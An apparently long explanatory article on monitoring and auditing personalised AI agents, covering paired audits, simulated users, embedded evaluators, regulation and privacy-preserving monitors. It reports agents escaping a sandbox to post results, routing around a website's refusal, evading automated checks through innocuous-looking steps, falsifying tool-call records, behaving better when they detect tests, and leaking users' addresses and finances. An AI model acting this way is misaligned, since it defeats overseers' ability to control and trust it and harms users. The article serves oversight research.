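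Suppose a fleet of agents makes 10,000 purchases without asking first, and the user had given standing permission for 9,900 of them but not for the other 100. A monitor without access to the permissions could flag all 10,000, with a precision of 1%, or none, with a recall of zero. Using a more capable model as the monitor would hardly help, because the purchases look the same. Even a simple program could pick out the 100 unauthorised purchases if it had access to the dated permissions.

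Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Companies that never specify what an agent may do will be checking it against a vague idea of good behaviour.

For a personalised agent, that boundary has to include the explicit limits its user set. Annica Benning asked to see swimsuits, so a monitor that compared the attempted purchase with her request could have stopped it. Robb's case is harder, because his recorded permission covered the message. A monitor could still have asked him to confirm before the agent first used a broad permission to send his home address to a stranger. Answering would have taken him a few seconds. But asking at the first use of every permission would make the agent tiresome, so the company would have to limit such questions to money,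 private information and irreversible actions.

Diario TI's comparison reports that a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents and became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent. Most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or an overeager agent rather than hostile intent. If the same is true of personalised agents in general, a monitor designed mainly to detect deception will miss most of what their users would object to.

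### Sequences, slow changes and groups

Checking each action separately creates too many false alarms on long tasks. If a harmless task has 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least one step raises a flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

It also misses harm that arises only from several steps combined, such as Mac's leak, in which a series of permitted steps moved private figures from the bank to a shared channel.

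OpenAI encountered the same weakness with its long-running model. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only in Slack, but the project's public instructions called for submitting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another case, the model evaded an automated check through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor should also assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working towards. It built one that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user decides whether to let it continue.

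One useful warning sign is an agent trying to get around a refusal. When the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied access to an OpenAI agent gathering public data on medical spending, the agent tried another route. Arora argues that a monitoring system should have treated this as a red flag. But good agents also look for alternatives. If an airline's site is down, most users would want the agent to try a travel agency. A monitor has to distinguish a failure from a refusal, and a declined payment card could be either.

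Some changes are too slow to stand out within any one task. Arora describes agents that gain access to more and more tools until they do far more than anyone approved. Suppose an agent's grocery orders grow by 1% a week. Each order looks normal beside the one before, but after a year the weekly bill is 68% higher. If the company had set a monitor to ask the user about any order more than 10% above the last amount the user confirmed, it would flag the growth within a few months. For weaker signs that recur, a running score such as CUSUM can add up the evidence.

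Other problems become visible only when many agents are monitored together. Roughly 700 took part in the July breach, and Arora says that none looked suspicious individually. Personalised agents could cause trouble together even without exchanging messages. If 1,000 users want a table at the same restaurant and their agents each check once a minute, the booking service receives 60,000 queries an hour, but a monitor assigned to one user would record only 60.

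To find this, a company has to add up its agents' actions for each outside service they affect, as well as for each user. The totals have to include activity that no monitor flagged, since each agent's share looks harmless. Arora says that nobody yet has good tools for watching interactions between agents from different companies. If the 1,000 agents were divided equally among ten companies, each company would count 6,000 queries an hour, and only the booking service could count all 60,000.

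## Auditing customised agents from inside and outside the company

A monitor can examine only what an agent happens to do. Matt Robb's agent may have looked safe until a stranger offered to buy something from Robb. An auditor could have sent the agent a fake offer beforehand and learned that it would give out his address.

### The paired audit

An auditor can find out how one user's customisation affects an agent by running the same tests with and without it. With the user's consent, the auditor copies the configuration into a sandbox, where stand-ins for the user's mail account, bank and shops accept the agent's actions without passing them on to anyone. The auditor then gives the agent a set of probes, which are prepared tasks that each offer a chance to go wrong, and runs the same probes on the same model with a blank configuration. Any difference beyond chance should come from the customisation,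 because nothing else has changed. In the equation B = f(M, S, C), the auditor holds M and C fixed and varies the user's part of S.

The auditor has to restore the copy before every probe, since an agent that writes to its memory would otherwise carry memories of one probe into the next. The blank configuration is more informative as a comparison if it has the same accounts, but with the company's default permissions and no memory or standing instructions. An agent with no accounts cannot misuse them, so comparing against one would show only that an agent needs access to do harm.

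Suppose the auditor runs 100 probes with these results:

| | Passes with blank configuration | Fails with blank configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with user's configuration | 81 | 2 |
| Fails with user's configuration | 12 | 5 |

The agent fails 17 probes with the user's configuration and seven without it. The 86 probes that came out the same both ways give no evidence about the direction of the difference, so the test uses only the other 14. If customisation had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. There are 91 ways for exactly 12 of them to fail only with the user's configuration, 14 ways for 13 to do so, and one way for all 14. The chance of 12 or more is therefore

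(91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 106 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.0065

Customisation could also have made the agent safer, so the auditor doubles this probability to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.013. This procedure is the exact version of McNemar's test. The estimated effect is ten extra failures per 100 probes, with a 95% interval of roughly three to 17.

Using the same probes on both sides makes the audit more sensitive. If 30 probes had failed on both sides instead of five, the failure rates would have been 42% and 32%. Treating these as results from two unrelated sets of probes would give a p-value of about 0.14, but comparing the results probe by probe would still give 0.013.

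The test doesn't show which of the 12 failures the configuration caused. Two probes failed only without the configuration, so perhaps two of the 12 failures also happened by chance. The auditor should repeat each of the 12 probes several times. Restoring the user's instructions, memory and permissions one at a time can then help to locate the cause, though some failures have more than one. For example, removing either of the two permissions behind Shane Mac's leak would have prevented it.

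An auditor who tests many users should also expect false alarms. Among 1,000 users whose customisation had no effect, up to 13 would get a p-value this low by chance.

### When a difference is a failure

Users customise agents to change how the agents behave, so an auditor has to judge each result by what that agent's user would accept. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on when agents should act, ask or refuse, used pairs of test cases that differed only in the agent's memory of the user, and that difference changed the right answer. For example, an agent can normally make a routine change to a file without asking, but it should ask first if its memory shows that the user regards such changes as irreversible. It should also go ahead with an action it would normally ask about if the user has already approved it. An agent that ignored memory and gave the same answer to both cases in a pair could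 get at most one right.

An auditor therefore needs some probes where the configuration should change the agent's behaviour and others where it should not. Two studies found large effects where there should have been none. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it, although the memories were truthful and came from ordinary use. Failures in tool calls also rose, because personal memories influenced the details that agents entered. An audit with 100 probes could easily detect a rise in sycophancy this large.

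*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless memories were more likely than agents with no memories to comply with harmful requests in most categories. Safety declined least with a memory system that stored abstract notes, and more with two that stored detailed episodes. Abstract notes may therefore be safer in this respect, even though repeated summarising can lose the conditions a user set. These results are benchmark averages, but a paired audit can show whether one person's configuration has the same effect.

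### What a paired audit can miss

Like a static test, an audit finds only failures that its probes give the agent a chance to make. Rare failures are also difficult to establish statistically. Even if every split result goes the same way, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when there are at least six. If customisation causes a failure in 1% of situations, an auditor would need about 600 probes to expect six split results. A single serious failure that recurs when the auditor repeats the probe deserves action whatever the p-value.

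Subtracting one side's failures from the other's also leaves out the five probes that failed both with and without customisation, but the user would suffer from those failures too. The auditor should therefore report the total of 17 failures as well as the difference of ten.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. If the agent in the example recognised half of the probes and behaved perfectly on those, the split results might fall from 12 and two to six and one. The p-value would then rise to 0.125, and the audit would miss a real effect.

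The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and blame the user's configuration for failures that the model would produce for anyone. This can happen because an empty memory is a clue that nobody real is using the agent, so the agent may behave well only in the blank run. A third run with another consenting user's configuration would help, because the auditor could then compare two runs that look equally real. Copying probes from the user's past tasks would also make them harder to recognise as tests.

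### Simulated users and how they differ from people

Many probes need somebody to answer the agent's questions. If each run took five minutes, running 100 probes twice would take nearly 17 hours of a real user's time. Companies can instead have a model play the user.

A tester begins with a profile, such as a freelance designer who dislikes phone calls and wants to be asked before any purchase over $200. A model playing this person talks to the agent about everyday matters, and the agent builds up a memory from the conversations. For each probe, the tester gives the simulated user a goal and some facts to reveal when the agent needs them. The simulated customers in τ-bench follow written instructions of this kind. The agent in τ-bench looks up and changes records in a database, and a program compares the database's final state with the expected one.

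With 1,000 profiles, 100 probes and two runs of each probe, the company would have to run 200,000 conversations. If 1,000 ran at once and each took five minutes, they would finish in about 17 hours. Running the same 200 conversations with each agent in a fleet of a million would take nearly two years. Simulation can cover many kinds of user, but a company that wants to check every agent needs far more computing power or far fewer probes.

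The results are useful only if simulated users behave enough like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people take the customer's place in 165 τ-bench tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulators. For each measured habit, such as expressing uncertainty, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

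where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 40.

The index combined four kinds of behaviour with how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to supply all the information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. They also gave higher ratings than people did. Models trained to imitate users did no better than the best general models.

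The gap was smaller for the agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the success rates with simulated and real users. The average was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. A simulator can therefore predict success fairly well even if it speaks quite unlike a customer. But an audit that tests whether an agent gives in to impatient users needs a simulator that behaves impatiently.

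In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found larger errors. They kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could mistake a change of that size for an improvement in its agent.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, and in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded in three of five attempts. Luck probably explains part of the first gap, because the researchers picked the hardest tasks based on five failed attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five 17% of the time. Luck is a less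 likely explanation for the second gap. The agent's average success rate with the simulated user was 68%, so more attempts at these tasks would probably have raised its rate above 60% and widened the gap.

The errors also varied between groups. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. An audit with simulated users could therefore miss failures that affect a minority of users.

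Participants in both studies played assigned roles, and none had months of history with the agent, so real owners might differ from simulated users even more than these participants did. For now, simulated users are better for showing that a failure is possible than for estimating how often it happens. A company that wants a failure rate should repeat some of the probes with consenting users and measure how much the results differ. Differences between the two sides of a paired audit may be more reliable than the failure rates themselves, because the same simulated user appears on both sides.

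### Choosing which agents to audit

A company that can't audit every agent has to choose which ones to audit. Suppose it has a million agents and can audit 1,000. It classes 20,000 as high-risk because they can either spend money or both read private information and send messages. If 5% of these and 0.1% of the others are misaligned, there are 1,000 misaligned agents in the high-risk group and 980 outside it.

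If the company audited 1,000 agents at random, it would find about two bad ones, assuming it recognised every bad agent it examined. Auditing 1,000 high-risk agents would reveal about 50, but the company would learn nothing about the 980 bad agents elsewhere. If it instead audited 700 high-risk agents and 300 randomly chosen others, it would find about 35 bad agents in the first group and most likely none in the second.

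Those 300 random audits are still worth doing, because they test the company's judgement about which settings are risky. If the company had overlooked a dangerous combination of settings that 2% of the other users had, the audits would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one user with that combination. But by the rule of three, they can't rule out a problem that affects fewer than 1% of the other users.

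The need for consent weakens these conclusions. If only 30% of invited users agree, and users whose agents store sensitive memories are more likely to refuse, the sample will contain too few of the agents that could do the most harm. The company can check for this by comparing the permissions and usage of users who agreed with those of users who refused. It should also audit some agents again after a new model, a new permission or a complaint.

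### Evaluators inside the company

A company that audits its own agents also chooses the probes and decides what to publish. Outsiders have usually had much less access, typically sending test questions to a model before its release. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's.

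The evaluators would need access to infrastructure, including monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and internal models. They would also interview staff, attend meetings, and read documents such as agent logs and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If the developer refuses a request, it should give a specific reason. The assessment should run continuously, and the evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nobody resolved them.

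Two short assessments had already taken place. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the software misidentify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The monitoring also missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent delegates work to. An outside test of the model could not have found either problem.

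In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and analysis with AI tools cost about $400,000. They could not query the model involved, and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents used techniques that falsified the record of their tool calls. An auditor of personalised agents would therefore also need records that the agent cannot edit.

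Developers may hesitate to give outside evaluators access because the evaluators could learn trade secrets or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and because supporting them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors, and suggest company-managed devices and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. They also suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings, but if developers withdrew only after bad results, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

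The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But the proposal concentrates on how developers monitor, restrict and align the agents they use internally, and does not set out how to examine a customer's agent. Evaluators with this access could still check a company's paired audits, for example by drawing their own random sample of consenting users and writing probes that the company had not seen. A startup that builds agents on another company's model would need its own evaluators, because its software and its users' configurations are not on the model developer's systems.

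### What NIST's workshops found

Outside evaluators would also need agreed methods, which are still at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, surveys the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, and sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

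| Category | What it measures | A difficulty found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Reliable reference answers are often missing |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little is known about what users intend |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
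| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Few organisations track breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Measures of benefit to people are undeveloped |

Misalignment in a personalised agent can fall into several of these categories. Robb's agent functioned as designed, so his complaint belongs mainly under human factors. That category had the longest list of gaps, and workshop participants gave it proportionally more attention than the papers did. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have underexplored it. One participant warned that people ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, which would bias any failure rate based on the replies.

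Other gaps affected every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and better ways to share information about incidents. They also described a conflict between monitoring and privacy, and worried about the cost of monitoring agents on long tasks. Open questions included whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk, how often it should happen and how it differs from an audit.

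The publication records what practitioners said and contains no recommendations for companies. Its workshops and literature search ended more than a year before Grok Bot, Muse and dots appeared, so it has no measurements of personalised agents. However, its list of missing methods is closely relevant to them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to have a plan for monitoring it after release. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

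These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

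A personal assistant that answers email and books restaurants would usually fall outside both groups, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is intended to do. An agent is not high-risk just because it can spend a user's money. The Act uses the term "deployers" for those who use a system under their own authority, but people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

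However, customisation could change an agent's legal position. A shop owner who sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants has given it one of the listed uses. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, including monitoring and logging. She could probably not fulfil them without the agent company's help, since the company holds most of the records.

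Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, can still apply to an ordinary assistant. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have further obligations, and a code of practice commits its signatories to independent evaluations of the model, but not of each user's agent.

### Does monitoring suit an artificial agent?

Legal duties to monitor AI resemble older ways of overseeing people who act on behalf of others. The law calls the person who delegates the principal and the person who acts for them the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, so employers supervise staff and shareholders rely on audits. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that such remedies may work poorly for AI agents.

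Monitoring is imperfect even when the agent is a person. Clients may hire an adviser because they lack the knowledge to judge the advice themselves, and nobody may be able to tell at the time whether an investment was sound. Kolt argues that AI agents make monitoring harder because they can act at superhuman speed and scale, and in ways that people do not expect. Having people check everything would also defeat the purpose of delegating. AI monitors could keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and their presence may lead people to trust the agents more. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, it does not prevent or punish it.

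Kolt himself supplies much of the best reply. Developers can automatically record an agent's actions and read the reasoning that precedes them, although that reasoning is not always reliable. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with people. In a paired audit, for example, the auditor copies an agent, erases everything the copy knows about the user, and has both repeat the same day's work. The agent's speed matters less in such a test, because the auditor can stop the agent, restore it and run it again. A monitor that can pause an agent, as OpenAI's can, may also prevent the next harmful step.

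This reply is convincing for the company, which has the model, the logs and the sandbox, but weaker for the principal. Shane Mac could not copy his two Grok Bot agents and test the copies on an invented Slack channel before he connected his bank account. Unless companies offer users such a test, or let evaluators run it for them, the person an agent works for will be less able to check it than the company that supplied it.

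## Monitoring agents without exposing their users' private data

A company checking Shane Mac's agents on his behalf would need records of what they did, and those records contain his bank balances. Other users' records contain medical appointments, family arguments and passwords. An agent's memory can reveal private details even without these records. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its summary of a user, under headings such as "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" and "Helpful User Insights".

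A company could protect its users by deleting every record as soon as a task ends, but it would then miss any problem that shows up only across several tasks. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to an attack. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

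A monitor can work while storing very little data. CUSUM needs to keep only a running score for each agent, and a monitor that watches for growing grocery bills needs only the last amount the user confirmed. But an investigator can't work out what went wrong from a single number, so finding a problem takes less private data than explaining it. The main designs differ in where they keep the rest of the evidence.

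| Design | What it keeps | Who can read it | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention with possible review | Full text, held for the company for a limited time | Approved reviewers | Patterns within that time |
| Signals only | Full text, under the customer's control | The customer; the company sees only the type of alert | Patterns that the software already recognises |
| Monitor on the user's device | The trace, on the device | The user | Problems with that user's agent |
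| Monitor in sealed hardware | Encrypted text in the cloud | The user | Whatever the approved software looks for |
| Aggregate analysis | Summaries and counts for groups of users | The company's analysts | Problems that many users share |

### Thirty days of stored text

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required all inputs to and outputs from its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps nothing after answering a request. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

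By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A reviewer with the full text can work out what happened if the cause is recent. Thirty days of records would show an agent refusing a breakfast meeting in September, but not the conversation in March that explained the refusal. A reviewer could also miss slow changes, because a grocery bill that grows by 1% a week rises by only about 4% in thirty days. Keeping a year of text would help with both problems, but a data breach or court order could then expose about twelve times as much.

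Business customers objected to the rule, as Anthropic had predicted, even though Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company did not apply it to its latest Opus model. On 23 November, Anthropic began releasing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which still requires customers to keep 30 days of text but lets them store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic's software scans the stored text from time to time. If it finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details from the transcript. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data.

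### Alerts without the content

OpenAI had previewed a similar arrangement, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, whereas OpenAI's earlier checks for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems analyse it and raise an alert if they find a risk. The customer sees the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. A customer who disagrees with OpenAI's response can choose to share evidence and appeal.

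OpenAI employees who see only an alert's category and severity can't tell a real case from a false alarm, and false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when bad behaviour is rare. Further automated checks could remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI would then depend on its customers to explain the remaining alerts, and a customer planning an attack would be unlikely to help.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI had promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that the rollout began that month, but that in late November only a small group of companies had access and OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI published the white paper. iXBT mentions neither the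 paper nor a false-positive rate, and OpenAI's preview gives no error rates.

### Would this work for a consumer?

OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing mainly as a way to catch misuse by business customers. Axios reports that it does not cover the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, whose data settings stay the same. Pro subscribers were among the first to get dots, so the protection excludes some of the users whose agents hold the most personal information.

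The design may still suit misalignment better than misuse. A customer who misuses a model wants to hide the evidence, but a user whose agent has misbehaved wants to know about it and can judge the alert better than OpenAI's staff. OpenAI mentions an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Software could detect this without knowing what else the user wants, because the instruction is explicit.

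A monitor that checks only explicit limits, as this system does, would probably catch Annica Benning's purchase but miss the other three reported failures. Even an alert about constant searching might not have helped Resy, since the customer wanted the table and could have ignored the alert. OpenAI could add up such alerts across users, but only if each one named the outside service.

Consumers also don't have a security team to investigate alerts. An alert reading "Unauthorised disclosure, high severity" would mean little to Mac without a link to the Slack post and a list of the people who could see it.

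Protecting users' records with encryption is also difficult, because the computer running an always-on agent needs access to them at all hours, even while the user sleeps. If the company owns that computer, a key in the user's name gives little protection unless the company is unable to read the data on it.

### Monitors on a phone or in sealed hardware

A monitor on the user's phone or laptop could read the whole trace and keep a year of history without giving the company a copy. But Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer. These agents would have to send their traces to the user's device, and the monitor could not stop any of their actions while the device was off.

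A phone can also run only a fairly small model. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, is a small model that finds personal information in text so that software can mask it. OpenAI says it has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), which would take up 1.5 gigabytes at one byte each. The filter looks for eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It could probably have spotted Robb's address in an outgoing message, but it would have been less useful to Mac, because none of the eight categories covers a bank balance.

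Confidential computing tries to make a cloud computer as private as the user's own. The processor runs a program in an isolated area and encrypts the memory it uses, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Remote attestation lets the user check this from a distance:

1. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
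3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version outsiders have inspected.
4. If they match, the device releases the key to the user's data.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a service of this kind, called Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. *Improving Safety with Privacy* (Tetali), an abstract for a talk by an OpenAI employee, argues that these technologies can support safety checks as well as privacy. For a personal agent, the company could run the monitor inside the sealed area, where it would read everything but release only an alert.

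Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is safe. A malicious monitor could leak private data through its alerts. If alerts have 20 categories and five levels of severity, each of the 100 combinations could stand for two digits, so eight alerts could leak a 16-digit card number. Outsiders therefore need to inspect the monitor's code, and the company should limit how often the monitor can send alerts. The hardware can also have flaws. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted secrets from Intel's version of this technology, including keys that it used for attestation.

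Sealed hardware also makes false alarms harder to fix. If the monitor keeps flagging harmless payments, the company's engineers can't open those cases to find out why. They have to reproduce the problem with invented data or find users who agree to share theirs.

### Finding patterns in groups

A company also needs to know which problems are common in its fleet. Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to answer such questions about chatbot use without having analysts read individual conversations. A model first records facts about each conversation, such as what the user was trying to do. Software turns these records into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar conversations, and uses them to group the conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and is instructed to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that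 are too small, and an automated check removes summaries that might still identify someone.

This method might produce a group of agent conversations titled "agent sent a pickup address before the user agreed to a sale". If hundreds of people had made Robb's mistake, the company could learn about it without reading their messages.

Clio's protections depend on the model following its instructions, and they set no mathematical limit on what the summaries reveal about a person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google added such a limit in *Urania* (2025). Like Clio, their system groups conversations, but it picks keywords for each group using counts with random noise added. A model then writes the summary from the keywords without seeing the conversations.

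The limit comes from differential privacy, which compares what would happen with and without one person's data. A method satisfies it if, for every possible result and every person,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so one person's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

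Suppose a company wants to count the users whose agents have given out an address without asking. One person can change the count by at most one. The company can therefore satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The width of the distribution is set by

b = 1 ÷ ε = 2

and its standard deviation is √2 × b, or about 2.8 users. The noise stays within six users in either direction 95% of the time. If the true count were 250, the published figure would usually be between 244 and 256, which is easily accurate enough.

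This works only if the company counts each user once. If it counted failures instead, and one user could have up to 20, the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 57. The company could still measure how many users were badly served by counting those with at least five failures in a month. If 2% of a million users had agents that failed this often, the count would be around 20,000, and noise of a few users would make no practical difference.

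### Why the noise hides a single victim

The same noise matters a lot when a failure affects one or two people. Suppose the company tracks 1,000 kinds of failure and investigates any whose published count is above 10.

| Users affected | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

A failure that affects one person is very unlikely to stand out, and a better statistical method can't change this. By definition, one person's data can raise the chance of an investigation by a factor of at most 1.65. If the company lowered its threshold for investigating enough to catch most failures with one victim, it would also investigate a large share of the failures that affected nobody.

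Minimum group sizes have a similar effect. If a million users were spread evenly across the 59,049 possible sets of rules for ten kinds of action, each set would have about 17 users, and a rule that hid groups of fewer than 50 would hide every group. Real users would cluster on the default settings, leaving even fewer with each unusual combination. Release tests are least likely to have covered the agents of users with these unusual combinations.

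A company can recover some of this information by grouping users by what went wrong rather than by how they set up their agents. Many failures that look personal have a shared cause, as the tests of sycophancy showed, but Mac may have been the only user whose agent failed as it did.

Repeated counting makes the problem worse, because each new count reveals a little more about the same people. The values of ε add up under the simplest accounting rule. To publish a count every week for a year and keep the total at 0.5, the company would need an ε of about 0.0096 each week, and the standard deviation of the noise would rise to 147 users. More refined accounting allows less noise, but tracking drift still weakens privacy far more than taking a single measurement.

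Somebody also has to hold the true count before adding the noise. If users don't trust the company with it, their devices can add noise themselves by sometimes misreporting whether the failure happened. At ε = 0.5, each device would report correctly 62% of the time. The company could correct for the false reports on average, but with a million users its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2,000 users instead of 2.8. Counting in sealed hardware could avoid most of that loss of accuracy.

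A monitor can still tell the affected user about a failure. The noise protects users from people who see the published counts, so an alert to Mac about his own records doesn't need it. A company could therefore use noisy counts to find widespread failures and send users exact, private alerts about the rest. It would not learn how many of these rarer failures there were unless users chose to report them.

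### People who read conversations

Human review avoids the noise but exposes users' private data. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive information, to improve OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that hundreds of contractors summarise what each user was trying to do and rate several possible answers from one to seven. The contractors don't see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's memories, which can include a location.

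OpenAI runs the conversations through Privacy Filter before review, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. The setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, switching it off does not remove chats OpenAI already holds.

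Other companies also have people review users' conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media, which published Cox's investigation, that it does this only if the user has switched on a setting to help improve its models (The Insider, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*). Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information. One contractor who reviewed thousands of Meta AI chats a week saw personal information in more than half of them (Entrepreneur, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*).

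Project Lily is meant to improve answers, and OpenAI runs its manual safety checks separately. But monitoring also needs human readers to some extent, because model judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people. Readers other than the user may also notice things the user doesn't. For example, Project Lily's reviewers mark answers down for sycophancy, which users often reward.

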